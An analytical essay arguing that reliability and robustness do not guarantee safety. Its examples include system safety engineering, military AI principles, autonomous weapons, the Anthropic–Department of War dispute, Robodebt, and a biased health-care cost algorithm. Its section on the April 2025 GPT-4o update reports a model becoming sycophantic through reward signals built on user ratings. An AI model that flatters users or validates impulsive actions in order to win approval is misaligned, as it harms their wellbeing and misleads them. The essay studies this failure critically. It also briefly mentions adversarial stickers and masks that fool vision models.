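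Flights can be safe with unreliable forecasts because the measurements and the pilots are dependable. The example therefore shows that a safe system can have an unreliable component, but not that a system can be safe when nothing in it is reliable. Even the railway signal is safe only if it reliably turns red when the circuit breaks.

With these examples, all four combinations have at least one case:

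| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | A gun that fires every time, in an empty desert | A chemical plant that makes its product reliably while releasing toxins |
| Unreliable | Fallible weather forecasts, used by trained pilots who also have live measurements | The DC-10's cargo door, which could open in flight |

Reliability does not guarantee safety, since the top right cell of the table contains reliable systems that are unsafe. The bottom left cell shows that a system can also be safe when some of its parts are unreliable. The table shows only that each combination exists, so most reliable systems could still be safe. It also treats reliability and safety as yes-or-no properties, though both are matters of degree.

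### Unsafe requirements

Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that flawed requirements, rather than coding errors, caused nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years. She later reported that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she had seen over a forty-year career came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements.

A reliable system can be unsafe partly because of how companies divide the work. An expert on autopilots decides how an autopilot should behave, then describes this to a software engineer who knows much less about flying. Anything the expert forgets to mention or considers too obvious may be missing from the program. In an accident at a British chemical reactor, nobody had told the programmers that the water valve had to open before the catalyst valve, and they apparently assumed the order did not matter.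 In another case, an F-18 fighter was lost after it got into a position that the software had no instructions for, because the engineers had thought it impossible.

Ordinary testing is poor at finding gaps in the requirements, because testers check software against those same requirements. If the requirements don't specify the order in which the valves must open, a program that opens them in the wrong order passes.

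The evidence for Leveson's "nearly all" is less clear. Leveson cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that affected safety came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. This supports the claim, but the study covered only two spacecraft and counted errors found in testing rather than accidents.

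Johnson and Holloway are more sceptical. They cite a review by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of incidents in industrial control systems, which attributed 40% to requirements, 26% to hardware, 17% to the way people used the system, 11% to software bugs and 6% to maintenance. Requirements are the largest group but account for less than half of the incidents. Among incidents attributed to either requirements or bugs, requirements account for about 78% (40 out of 51), which is closer to Leveson's claim.

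Such percentages also depend heavily on who does the sorting. Johnson and Holloway compare two studies of software bug reports, one that traced 24% of the bugs to requirements and another that traced only 8% to them. They attribute the difference to the categories the researchers used.

Their main worry is hindsight bias. After an accident, someone can nearly always think of a requirement that would have prevented it, and then conclude that its absence was the cause. With the engine controllers in Australia, for example, the manufacturer changed how the software filled unused memory, which suggests that engineers had missed a requirement about memory errors. But the solder joints had also cracked, and focusing on the missing requirement could distract from the circuit board. If every accident counts as a missing requirement, Leveson's "nearly all" becomes true almost by definition and gives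 little information about the world.

Despite this criticism, the claim that reliability is not sufficient for safety holds. It is true as long as some accidents come from dangerous requirements, and Johnson and Holloway do not deny that some do.

### Robustness

The same argument applies to robustness. A robust system keeps behaving the same way when something disturbs it, and whether that is good depends on how it was behaving.

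The usual mathematical definition makes this easy to see. *Machine Learning in Production* expresses robustness as a condition on a model f, which turns an input x into an output f(x):

for all x and x′, if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′)

Here d measures how different two inputs are, and ε is the largest difference that counts as small. In words, inputs that are nearly the same must produce the same output. For example, a photograph of a stop sign and a slightly blurred copy should get the same label.

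Robustness in this sense is not sufficient for safety, because the formula does not require the output to be correct or harmless. Consider a model for a self-driving car that labels every image "clear road". Any two images get the same label, so the model satisfies the condition however large ε is, but a car relying on it would hit pedestrians in its path.

The broader definition of robustness, as continued good performance under disturbance, excludes the useless model but not the facial recognition system. If that system also works in poor light and on partly covered faces, it is more robust, and its targets have fewer ways to avoid it. Similarly, a model that has learned the wrong goal may keep pursuing it in unfamiliar surroundings.

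A safe system does not strictly need a robust model either. The textbook describes a system designed to cope with a fragile one. It checks each prediction by testing whether similar inputs give the same result. If they don't, the system can ignore the prediction and switch to a backup or ask a person. In practice this may be too slow, because a single check can take as much computing as several thousand ordinary predictions.

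Robustness still protects people when the behaviour it preserves is safe. The textbook also describes an experiment in which a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign after researchers put small stickers on it. A car that relied on this model could cause a crash, and a more robust model would reduce that danger.

### Is safety just reliability against a better specification?

Someone could accept these examples and still object that they show only bad specifications. If the chemical plant's owner adds "cause no harm" to the specification, every toxic release becomes a failure. A plant that reliably met the new specification would be safe, so safety would be a kind of reliability.

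Leveson offers a partial answer by separating a system's mission from its safety constraints. The mission is the reason the system exists, such as producing chemicals in the case of a chemical plant. The constraints limit how the system may pursue that mission, for example by forbidding the plant to expose people nearby to toxins. Both can appear in the same document, but a system can meet its safety constraints while failing its mission. If the owner emptied the plant and closed it for good, it would produce no chemicals, but it would no longer expose anyone to toxins.

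A little probability shows how much of the objection survives. Let M stand for meeting all the mission requirements over a year, and C for meeting all the safety constraints. The chance of meeting both can never be greater than the chance of meeting the constraints alone:

P(M and C) ≤ P(C)

If the plant has a 99.9% chance of meeting the whole specification, it has at least a 99.9% chance of meeting its safety constraints. The objector is therefore right that high reliability would be enough for safety if the constraints cover every unacceptable harm.

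Reliability would still not be necessary for safety. For the closed plant, P(C) is close to 1 but P(M and C) is zero, so the plant is safe even though it is completely unreliable when measured against the full specification.

A single figure for how often a plant meets its full specification also doesn't show whether its failures endanger people living nearby. Suppose one plant misses its production target on 30 days of the year but never releases toxins, while a second always meets its target but releases toxins on 30 days. Each meets its full specification on 335 of 365 days, or about 92% of the time. An inspector has to count breaches of the constraints separately to tell the two plants apart.

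The objector can agree to that and define safety as reliability with respect to the constraints alone. Avižienis and colleagues measured safety in a similar way, by counting only catastrophic failures. The definition is reasonable, but it depends on somebody having already worked out which constraints the system needs.

Adding "cause no harm" to a specification does not make a reliable system safe, because an engineer cannot test a valve against those words. Someone first has to discover that opening the catalyst valve before the water valve is dangerous, and then write a rule about the order. This is harder for AI models, because the people who train a model often do not know where it will be used.

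Dulac and colleagues point out that an organisation that always put safety first would never launch a spacecraft or produce chemicals. A specification would therefore have to forbid only unacceptable harm, and engineers cannot determine what is acceptable by measuring how consistently a plant runs.

Leveson's distinction between mission and constraints is harder to draw in air traffic control and healthcare, where protecting people is part of the mission. A system also can't always satisfy its constraints by doing nothing. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay closed unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. A door that never opened would satisfy the first rule but could trap passengers in a fire.

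The objector could also say that all these difficulties come from how specifications are written, and that a perfect specification would remove them. This is logically correct, and Leveson's distinction does not refute it. The distinction matters because real specifications are incomplete, and someone has to look for the missing constraints. It does not show that those constraints need their own heading in a list of principles. An organisation could look for them just as carefully under a heading shared with reliability, as long as it did not treat a good production record as evidence that it had found them.

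## What does reliability mean for a system built to do damage?

Weapons are the clearest case for asking about harm separately from reliability, because the more consistently a weapon meets its specification, the more consistently it damages its targets. Safety constraints on a chemical plant limit the harm it may do while making chemicals. A missile's designers can also limit whom it harms, when and where, but they can't rule out all damage, because the missile's purpose is to destroy things.

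### Reliability in military AI principles

In 2020, the US military became the first to adopt ethical principles for AI, according to CDAO's *Responsible AI*, a web page from the defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office. The five principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Safety comes under "reliable" rather than having its own heading. The department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* says that each AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and that the department must test the capability's "safety, security, and effectiveness" within those uses throughout its life.

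A weapon's effectiveness includes the damage it does to its target, so testers must establish that the same weapon is both safe and destructive. This makes sense only if "safety", which the principle doesn't define, means something narrower than the absence of harm.

The "governable" principle covers unintended consequences and requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Only the "responsible" principle clearly covers harm that a commander intends, because it calls for personnel to exercise judgement and care when they use AI, but it sets no test for the weapon itself.

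Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own five principles in 2022, in a policy paper called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. *Measuring Robustness*, a discussion card for the ministry's project teams, explains that the principle of reliability requires a system to "fulfil its intended design and deployment criteria" and perform as expected within acceptable limits. The card advises developers to test the system in rare situations, with degraded inputs and under enemy interference, and to provide a fallback such as a safe mode or a handover to a human operator. A missile that stays on target while the enemy jams its signals would do well on such tests.

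The British list also has a principle of "bias and harm mitigation", separate from reliability, but it covers only "unexpected or unintended" harms. Another principle, "human-centricity", requires the ministry to consider a system's good and bad effects on people, a requirement broad enough to include the harm a weapon does on purpose.

The ministry still applies the British principles, through a policy called JSP 936. Britain operates under the November 2024 version, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website.

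The status of the American principles is less clear. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the government now calls the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. The Department of War (2026) accepts in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between a system's goals and those of its designers or users. Hegseth also ordered officials to make all existing AI guidance consistent with the strategy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the document omits the ethical principles.

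In a speech the same month, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department must use securely and within the law (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Neither reliability nor harm is part of the definition.

In June, President Trump restored reliability to the list of requirements. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability much as the IEC does, and also defines robustness, but it does not define safety. Its opening section mentions that AI can help operations minimise harm to civilians, but this is not among the qualities that systems must have.

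Trump also gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. According to the Department of War's summary, the 2023 version requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the 2020 principles. Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum withdraws those principles by name, but Hegseth's order to revise older guidance makes it unclear whether they still apply.

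### Two meanings of weapon safety

Engineers speak of safe weapons. The missile engineers who founded system safety wanted to keep missiles designed to destroy cities from exploding in their silos. "Accident safety" here means protecting operators and bystanders from unintended harm. It differs from harmlessness, which means causing no harm at all.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies the idea of accident safety to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. UNIDIR accepts that designers intend these weapons to harm people "within certain parameters". An accident is therefore a failure in which the weapon harms people it was not meant to harm, or harms people at an unintended time or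 place. If a drone destroys the tank it was sent to destroy, that is not an accident, even if it kills the people inside.

American policy has followed the same approach. The original 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, aimed to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements".

Both meanings can appear in one document. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. A loaded rifle could not meet that definition, but the standard directs engineers towards preventing "mishaps", which it defines mainly as events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. Because the definition of a mishap focuses on unintentional harm, engineers can in practice call a rifle safe.

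A weapon can be well protected against accidents, but it can't be harmless while doing what its designers built it to do. A nuclear missile that deters an attack and never leaves its silo may injure nobody, but it deters only because the enemy expects it to work if launched.

Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which falls between the two meanings. A general could argue that an accurate missile is safe because society tolerates risk to enemy soldiers in wartime, but the soldiers' own society would presumably disagree. Anyone who calls a weapon safe under this definition has to specify who decides what is tolerable and whose injuries count.

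### Which harm the laws of war permit

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, give a partial answer. Many of the main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Armed forces may attack enemy combatants and military objectives, but they may not deliberately attack civilians. They also may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

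The law permits some harm to civilians as a side effect of an attack on a military target. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Harm to enemy combatants doesn't count against the attack in this comparison, although other rules forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

The distinction between lawful and unlawful harm is therefore different from the distinction between intended and accidental harm. If a commander sends an accurate drone to kill a civilian, the killing is a crime but not an accident. If a lawful strike on an ammunition depot kills a civilian nearby, as the commander expected it might, the death may be legal even though nobody wanted it.

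A reliable weapon can also act unlawfully because circumstances have changed. UNIDIR lists changes after launch among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons. Suppose a drone is flying towards an enemy soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands. If the drone's specification describes targets only by uniform and location, the drone meets that specification by killing him. Engineers could add a safety constraint that forbids attacks on people who are surrendering, and then test how well the drone recognises them.

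Proportionality is harder to turn into a constraint. An engineer can estimate how many civilians are near a target, but whether their deaths would be "excessive" depends on the value of the target and on a judgement that lawyers and commanders may dispute. The engineer can't determine that from how often the drone hits what it aims at.

### Whose harm counts?

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whose injuries an assessor counts. Suppose an army launches an autonomous drone 100 times. Whenever the drone works correctly, it kills or injures three enemy soldiers. Whenever it makes an error, it harms one bystander on average, since most errors end in an empty field and a few end in a busy street. If r is the proportion of launches that go correctly, the average number of people harmed per launch is:

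3r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 2r

The total number of people harmed rises as the drone becomes more reliable. At 80% reliability, 100 launches harm 240 soldiers and 20 bystanders, 260 people in total. At 95%, they harm 285 soldiers and only 5 bystanders, 290 in total.

Someone who cares only about bystanders would say that the improvement made the drone much safer. Someone who counts every person equally would say that it made things worse. For views in between, let w be the weight of harm to one soldier compared with harm to one bystander. The weighted harm per launch is:

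3wr + (1 − r) = 1 + (3w − 1)r

This falls as r rises only if w is less than one third. No test of the drone can determine w.

The result also depends on how much harm the errors do. If an average error harmed five bystanders instead of one, raising reliability from 80% to 95% would reduce the number of people harmed from 340 to 310, even with everyone counted equally.

So far the army launches the same number of drones in each case. In reality a commander might respond to a better drone by using fewer of them, or by using many more:

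| Drone and use | Launches | Soldiers harmed | Bystanders harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% reliable | 100 | 240 | 20 | 260 |
| 95% reliable, same number of launches | 100 | 285 | 5 | 290 |
| 95% reliable, army stops after 80 correct strikes | about 84 | 240 | about 4 | about 244 |
| 95% reliable, army uses it four times as often | 400 | 1,140 | 20 | 1,160 |

If the army has a fixed number of targets, the more reliable drone harms fewer people in total. But if greater reliability encourages the army to use the drone four times as often, bystanders are no better off. Who gains or loses most from an improvement may therefore depend as much on military policy as on the drone.

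The table also leaves out the people the strikes protect. A drone that destroys a rocket launcher may save more lives than it takes, and in that case its reliability is valuable because of the damage it does.

### Two objections to autonomous weapons

People who oppose autonomous weapons often make two objections. One is that the weapons are not reliable enough, because they may mistake a civilian for a soldier or behave unpredictably under attack. The other is that it would be wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone even if it never made a mistake. To tell which objection a critic is making, one can ask whether they would still object to a weapon that worked perfectly.

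*Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's warning that more sophisticated systems become more unpredictable, which makes commanders feel less responsible for them. Better engineering might reduce that problem. But Asaro also contrasts weapons with self-driving cars, because with any weapon "you're intending to do harm", and he recommends prohibiting the automation of decisions to use lethal force.

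In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, separated the objection that machines are not reliable enough to use force from the objection that they should never decide who lives or dies. If the second objection is right, Heyns argued, no level of technical competence could justify using them. The usual reply is that a machine that makes fewer mistakes than frightened or angry soldiers would save lives. This is a strong answer to the first objection, but it doesn't refute the second, because it shows only that a ban might lead to deaths the machines would have prevented.

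The reliability objection may be permanent. UNIDIR argues that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will always have some accidents, and that human supervisors alone can't prevent them. If that is right, engineers might never make some autonomous weapons reliable enough. But the objection would still depend on evidence about performance, so a critic who relied on it would have to change position if that evidence changed.

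American policy mostly treats autonomy in weapons as a question of performance and human judgement. According to War on the Rocks, a defence commentary website, Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The 2023 version requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders exercise appropriate judgement and be shown to work reliably under realistic conditions.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that combines both approaches. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed tests to ensure that autonomous weapons are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", and a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But the draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, however well the AI performed in tests.

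### Anthropic and the defence department

The difference between the two objections mattered in a 2026 public dispute between the defence department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The department's new strategy required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of people in the United States.

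In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave a different kind of reason for each exception. On fully autonomous weapons, he wrote that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough". He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable. He added that the weapons would need oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist.

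The statement does not object to weapons as such, and it calls the partially autonomous ones in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. It describes "America's warfighters and civilians" as the people at risk, so its concern is accident safety rather than harmlessness.

Amodei argued that using AI for surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values". AI can combine scattered records of people's movements, web browsing and associations into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more reliable model would do this better, which would strengthen the objection. The same is true of Roel Dobbe's example of accurate facial recognition.

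One reader noticed the contrast the next day in a forum discussion of the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and called the position on weapons "not wrong but early". That seems a fair reading, because Amodei's reason was the unreliability of the models of February 2026, and it has to be re-examined as models change. TechCentral.ie's *Claude developer draws the line at autonomous weapons, mass surveillance* (2026) quotes a statement Anthropic made after the government had acted against the company, which again puts the unreliability of current models first.

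The department treated the disagreement as one about authority, rather than arguing that Claude was reliable enough. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, or mass surveillance of Americans. It wanted permission to use the model "for all lawful purposes". Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the department, made the issue of authority explicit when he accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the US military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

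Accounts differ on how the dispute began. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reports that Anthropic questioned the reported use of Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran, but Amodei says in his statement that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Freedberg reports that the government then cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts and called the company a "supply chain risk", and that Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits, which were continuing in June.

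Trump's memorandum of that month is meant to prevent a similar dispute. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which the military depends. The same paragraph requires AI to be reliable and robust. Under the memorandum's definition of reliability, a model that refuses a lawful order could count as failing to "perform as required", even if its developer added the refusal as a safety measure to prevent harm.

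### Google's weapons pledge

Google's earlier promise not to develop AI for weapons was an objection in principle, with no exception for weapons that worked well. Its 2018 AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help others do so.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* links the change to the view that democratic countries should lead in AI, and to the business opportunity in military technology. Google did not claim that AI had become reliable enough for weapons, and such a claim would not have addressed the pledge, because reliability had never been the reason for it.

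The revised principles still commit Google to testing, human oversight and measures against "unintended or harmful outcomes". They also refer to international law and human rights. But they no longer rule out products whose main purpose is to injure people. A company can therefore keep its commitments on reliability and safety testing while dropping its objection to systems built to do damage.

### Two civilian examples

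Drug-discovery software is normally designed to avoid toxic molecules. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported directing such software towards toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new.

The researchers made none of the molecules, so the experiment did not test how many would be as dangerous as predicted. Making and using a chemical weapon also involves many obstacles that software doesn't remove. But the software had not malfunctioned, and nobody had attacked it. It had performed well when judged only by its new goal, and more accurate predictions would have made it more dangerous.

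An app that creates sexual images of real people without their consent is reliable if it produces a convincing image every time, and robust if it can do so from a blurred or badly lit photograph. Both qualities make it more harmful to the people in the pictures. Much of the harm is psychological and social, so an assessor who counts only physical injury and property damage might miss it.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that offered such images. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, instead makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. It also requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In December 2025 the British government announced plans to ban the tools themselves.

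### Is the user or the system at fault?

Someone could object that the fault in these examples lies in people's purposes, not in the systems. A commander chooses the target, a researcher chooses to search for toxic molecules, and a user uploads a photograph of a classmate. On this view, a purpose, unlike an error rate, is not a property of a system, so a list of properties that AI systems should have would not need to include it.

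The drug-discovery experiment gives this objection some support. Very similar software can serve medicine or chemical warfare, and accuracy is useful for both. International law also sometimes considers purpose separately from the object. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity suit that purpose. An inspector therefore can't always tell from the molecule alone whether it is a weapon.

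Designers often build a purpose into a system. A 1995 international protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so inspectors can use the design as evidence of purpose. Developers can also build a purpose into a machine learning model, because its training objective is part of its specification. If they reward a model for finding toxic molecules, they have changed the system as well as their plans for it.

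If every user with harmful intentions disappeared, drug-discovery software would still have an important use. An app designed and advertised for undressing strangers in photos would have almost no use, except to a few people altering pictures of themselves, so its developer would find it much harder to blame the user.

General-purpose systems fall between these cases. Defense One noted that Grok, a chatbot the defence department was adopting, had become known for producing sexually explicit images of children when asked. Grok has many ordinary uses, so its purpose isn't to abuse people. But its developer can still control which images it produces, whatever a user asks for.

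Blaming the user also doesn't protect the victim. Restricting access to models that others could misuse, as Urbina and colleagues suggested, can prevent harm even when the user would deserve all the blame.

The objection is right that engineers can't settle every question about purpose. Testing a drone doesn't determine whether a war is just or whether a government should have the power to track its citizens. An organisation could reasonably put such questions under accountability, human rights or lawful use, and keep "safety" for harm that nobody intends. But that is no reason to put them under reliability, because a reliability test takes the system's purpose as given.

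## How often does harm come from systems that work as specified?

Unlike missiles or undressing apps, most AI systems are meant to do something useful without hurting anyone. If their harms nearly always came from malfunctions, better reliability would prevent most of the damage and a separate safety principle would add little.

Three well-documented cases suggest that systems can cause harm while working as specified, although in each case people can dispute whether the system did what it was supposed to do. But *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that AI products often hurt people because they don't work.

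### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals use software to pick out patients with complex illnesses for extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of one such commercial product. They used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review also cites industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

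The hospital needed to know who was sickest, but the algorithm used cost as a stand-in for illness. Cost is a plausible stand-in because sicker people usually cost more to treat, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

Suppose two patients have the same illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $10,000 next year, while the other struggles to get appointments and will cost $7,000. If the programme admits everyone predicted to cost more than $9,000, even a perfect prediction of both costs would admit only the first patient.

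The algorithm could have passed an accuracy test, even one that checked each race separately. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. It could also have passed tests of whether its scores were consistent or held up when records contained small errors.

A crude fairness check might have missed the algorithm's bias against Black patients, who were about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those it selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that their share would have been 46.5% without the bias, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports.

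Finding the problem required checking whether patients with the same score were equally ill. That check needs data about illness, such as each patient's number of chronic conditions, which a test of cost predictions doesn't use.

Obermeyer and colleagues also developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The same article repeats their warning that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. The 2025 work on racial biases in health-care data used only 1,024 patients to test a method for finding the least biased training target among total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported in 2024 that researchers had not agreed on any quantitative method for routinely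 checking whether deployed models worsen health disparities.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments that it believed it had overpaid. The scheme applied fixed rules and involved no machine learning, so its specification is unusually easy to read. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection of passages from the official inquiry, describes how it worked:

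1. The welfare department compared the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with the earnings that the recipient had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not explain the difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever this average was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system treated the benefit as overpaid and raised a debt.

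Suppose a woman is out of work and claims benefits from July to December, then earns A$26,000 from January to June. If her employer's record lists the whole year as the period she worked, the system spreads the money over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. It therefore counts A$13,000 as income for the 13 fortnights when she truthfully declared none, and calculates a debt she doesn't owe even though its arithmetic is correct.

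Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined each file and could ask employers for information. Under the new scheme, recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

An engineer testing the software against these rules could have found that it divided correctly, gave consistent answers and handled a huge workload. The first phase alone covered 866,857 possible overpayments. The department measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and by those measures senior managers reported great success.

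A pilot of Robodebt had already indicated what would happen to people who had worked for only part of the year. If its results held at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry and found it remarkable "how little thought was given to how it would affect welfare recipients".

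The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a call for a royal commission, estimated that about 433,000 people received false or unlawful debts, while a later count by the minister Bill Shorten, in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, was about 526,000. The inquiry also knew of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

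Robodebt is an imperfect example of a system that worked as specified. A whistleblower listed ordinary errors, such as counting income twice when the system misidentified an employer. A robustness test with misspelt or duplicated employer names might have caught that error. The inquiry also found that averaging broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, so if the law is part of the specification, the scheme failed to meet it from the first day.

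Officials wanted to save money, and nobody aimed to cause harm, but several people had good reason to expect it. The inquiry found that some officials concealed the scheme's lack of legal basis, and that the minister then in charge knew it was issuing inaccurate debt notices.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) treated the two kinds of test separately. It recommended that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions for "their technical aspects" and also for their impact on fairness, bias and usability.

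### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

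Before launch, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding and conversation, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety evaluations focused on malicious users but also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

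A thumbs up shows that a person liked an answer, but not whether being agreed with left them better off, for example when they were angry with a relative or wanted to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI needed to ask whether agreement helped people, both in single replies and over their whole time using the product. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

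OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This is the weakest of the three cases as evidence of harm, because OpenAI's account mentions concerns about mental health and risky behaviour but doesn't report that anyone was injured. In system safety terms, it describes a hazard. It is also debatable whether the model met its specification. The update probably matched what the combined rewards encouraged, but OpenAI's guide to model behaviour, the Model Spec, discourages sycophancy, and Willison called the problem a bug.

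Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch. It planned to consider these problems, which include hallucination, deception, personality and reliability, in its safety review. The company thus treated reliability as part of safety, while a reader who sees the two joined in one heading might treat safety as part of reliability.

### The case that AI often doesn't work

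Raji and colleagues would see a danger in dwelling on examples like these. They argue that people who debate the ethics of AI usually assume the products work, and that critics can make this mistake as easily as salespeople. Critics who warn that an AI system will manipulate millions of voters, for example, repeat the seller's claim that it can. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype".

Errors by automated systems have caused serious harm. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely accused people of unemployment fraud in more than 20,000 cases, and one of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. A facial recognition pilot by New York's transport authority reportedly had a 100% error rate, but the programme continued. Roel Dobbe uses facial recognition as an example of harm from correct matches, but an incorrect match led police to arrest Robert Williams.

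Raji and colleagues also have practical reasons for first asking whether a product works. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms and shouldn't be on sale, while people may never agree on how to weigh the benefits and harms of one that does. Performance is also easier to measure than most ethical properties, and consumer law already deals with defective products.

Raji and colleagues sort ten types of failure into four groups. They do not ask the question in the last column below, but the answers help show what they mean by a system that doesn't work.

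| Group | Type of failure | Example | Could the system still meet its written specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Inferring criminality from a face | Yes, if it only has to match the labels in its data |
| Impossible tasks | Practically impossible | Predicting crime from distorted police data | Yes, if it only has to predict recorded crime |
| Engineering | Design | Voice recognition used to identify cheating in UK English tests, which classed 97% of tests as suspicious | Yes, if the specification put catching cheats first |
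| Engineering | Implementation | An Idaho formula for disability benefits, built on corrupt data | Probably not |
| Engineering | Missing safety features | A smoke alarm that an accidental wave could turn off | Yes, if nobody specified a failsafe |
| After deployment | Lack of robustness | A search engine that listed what not to do in a seizure as advice | No |
| After deployment | Adversarial attack | Printed masks that fool face recognition | Only if the specification ignores attacks |
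| After deployment | Unanticipated interaction | Las Vegas police searching with unsuitable photographs | Yes, because the photographs are outside its stated conditions |
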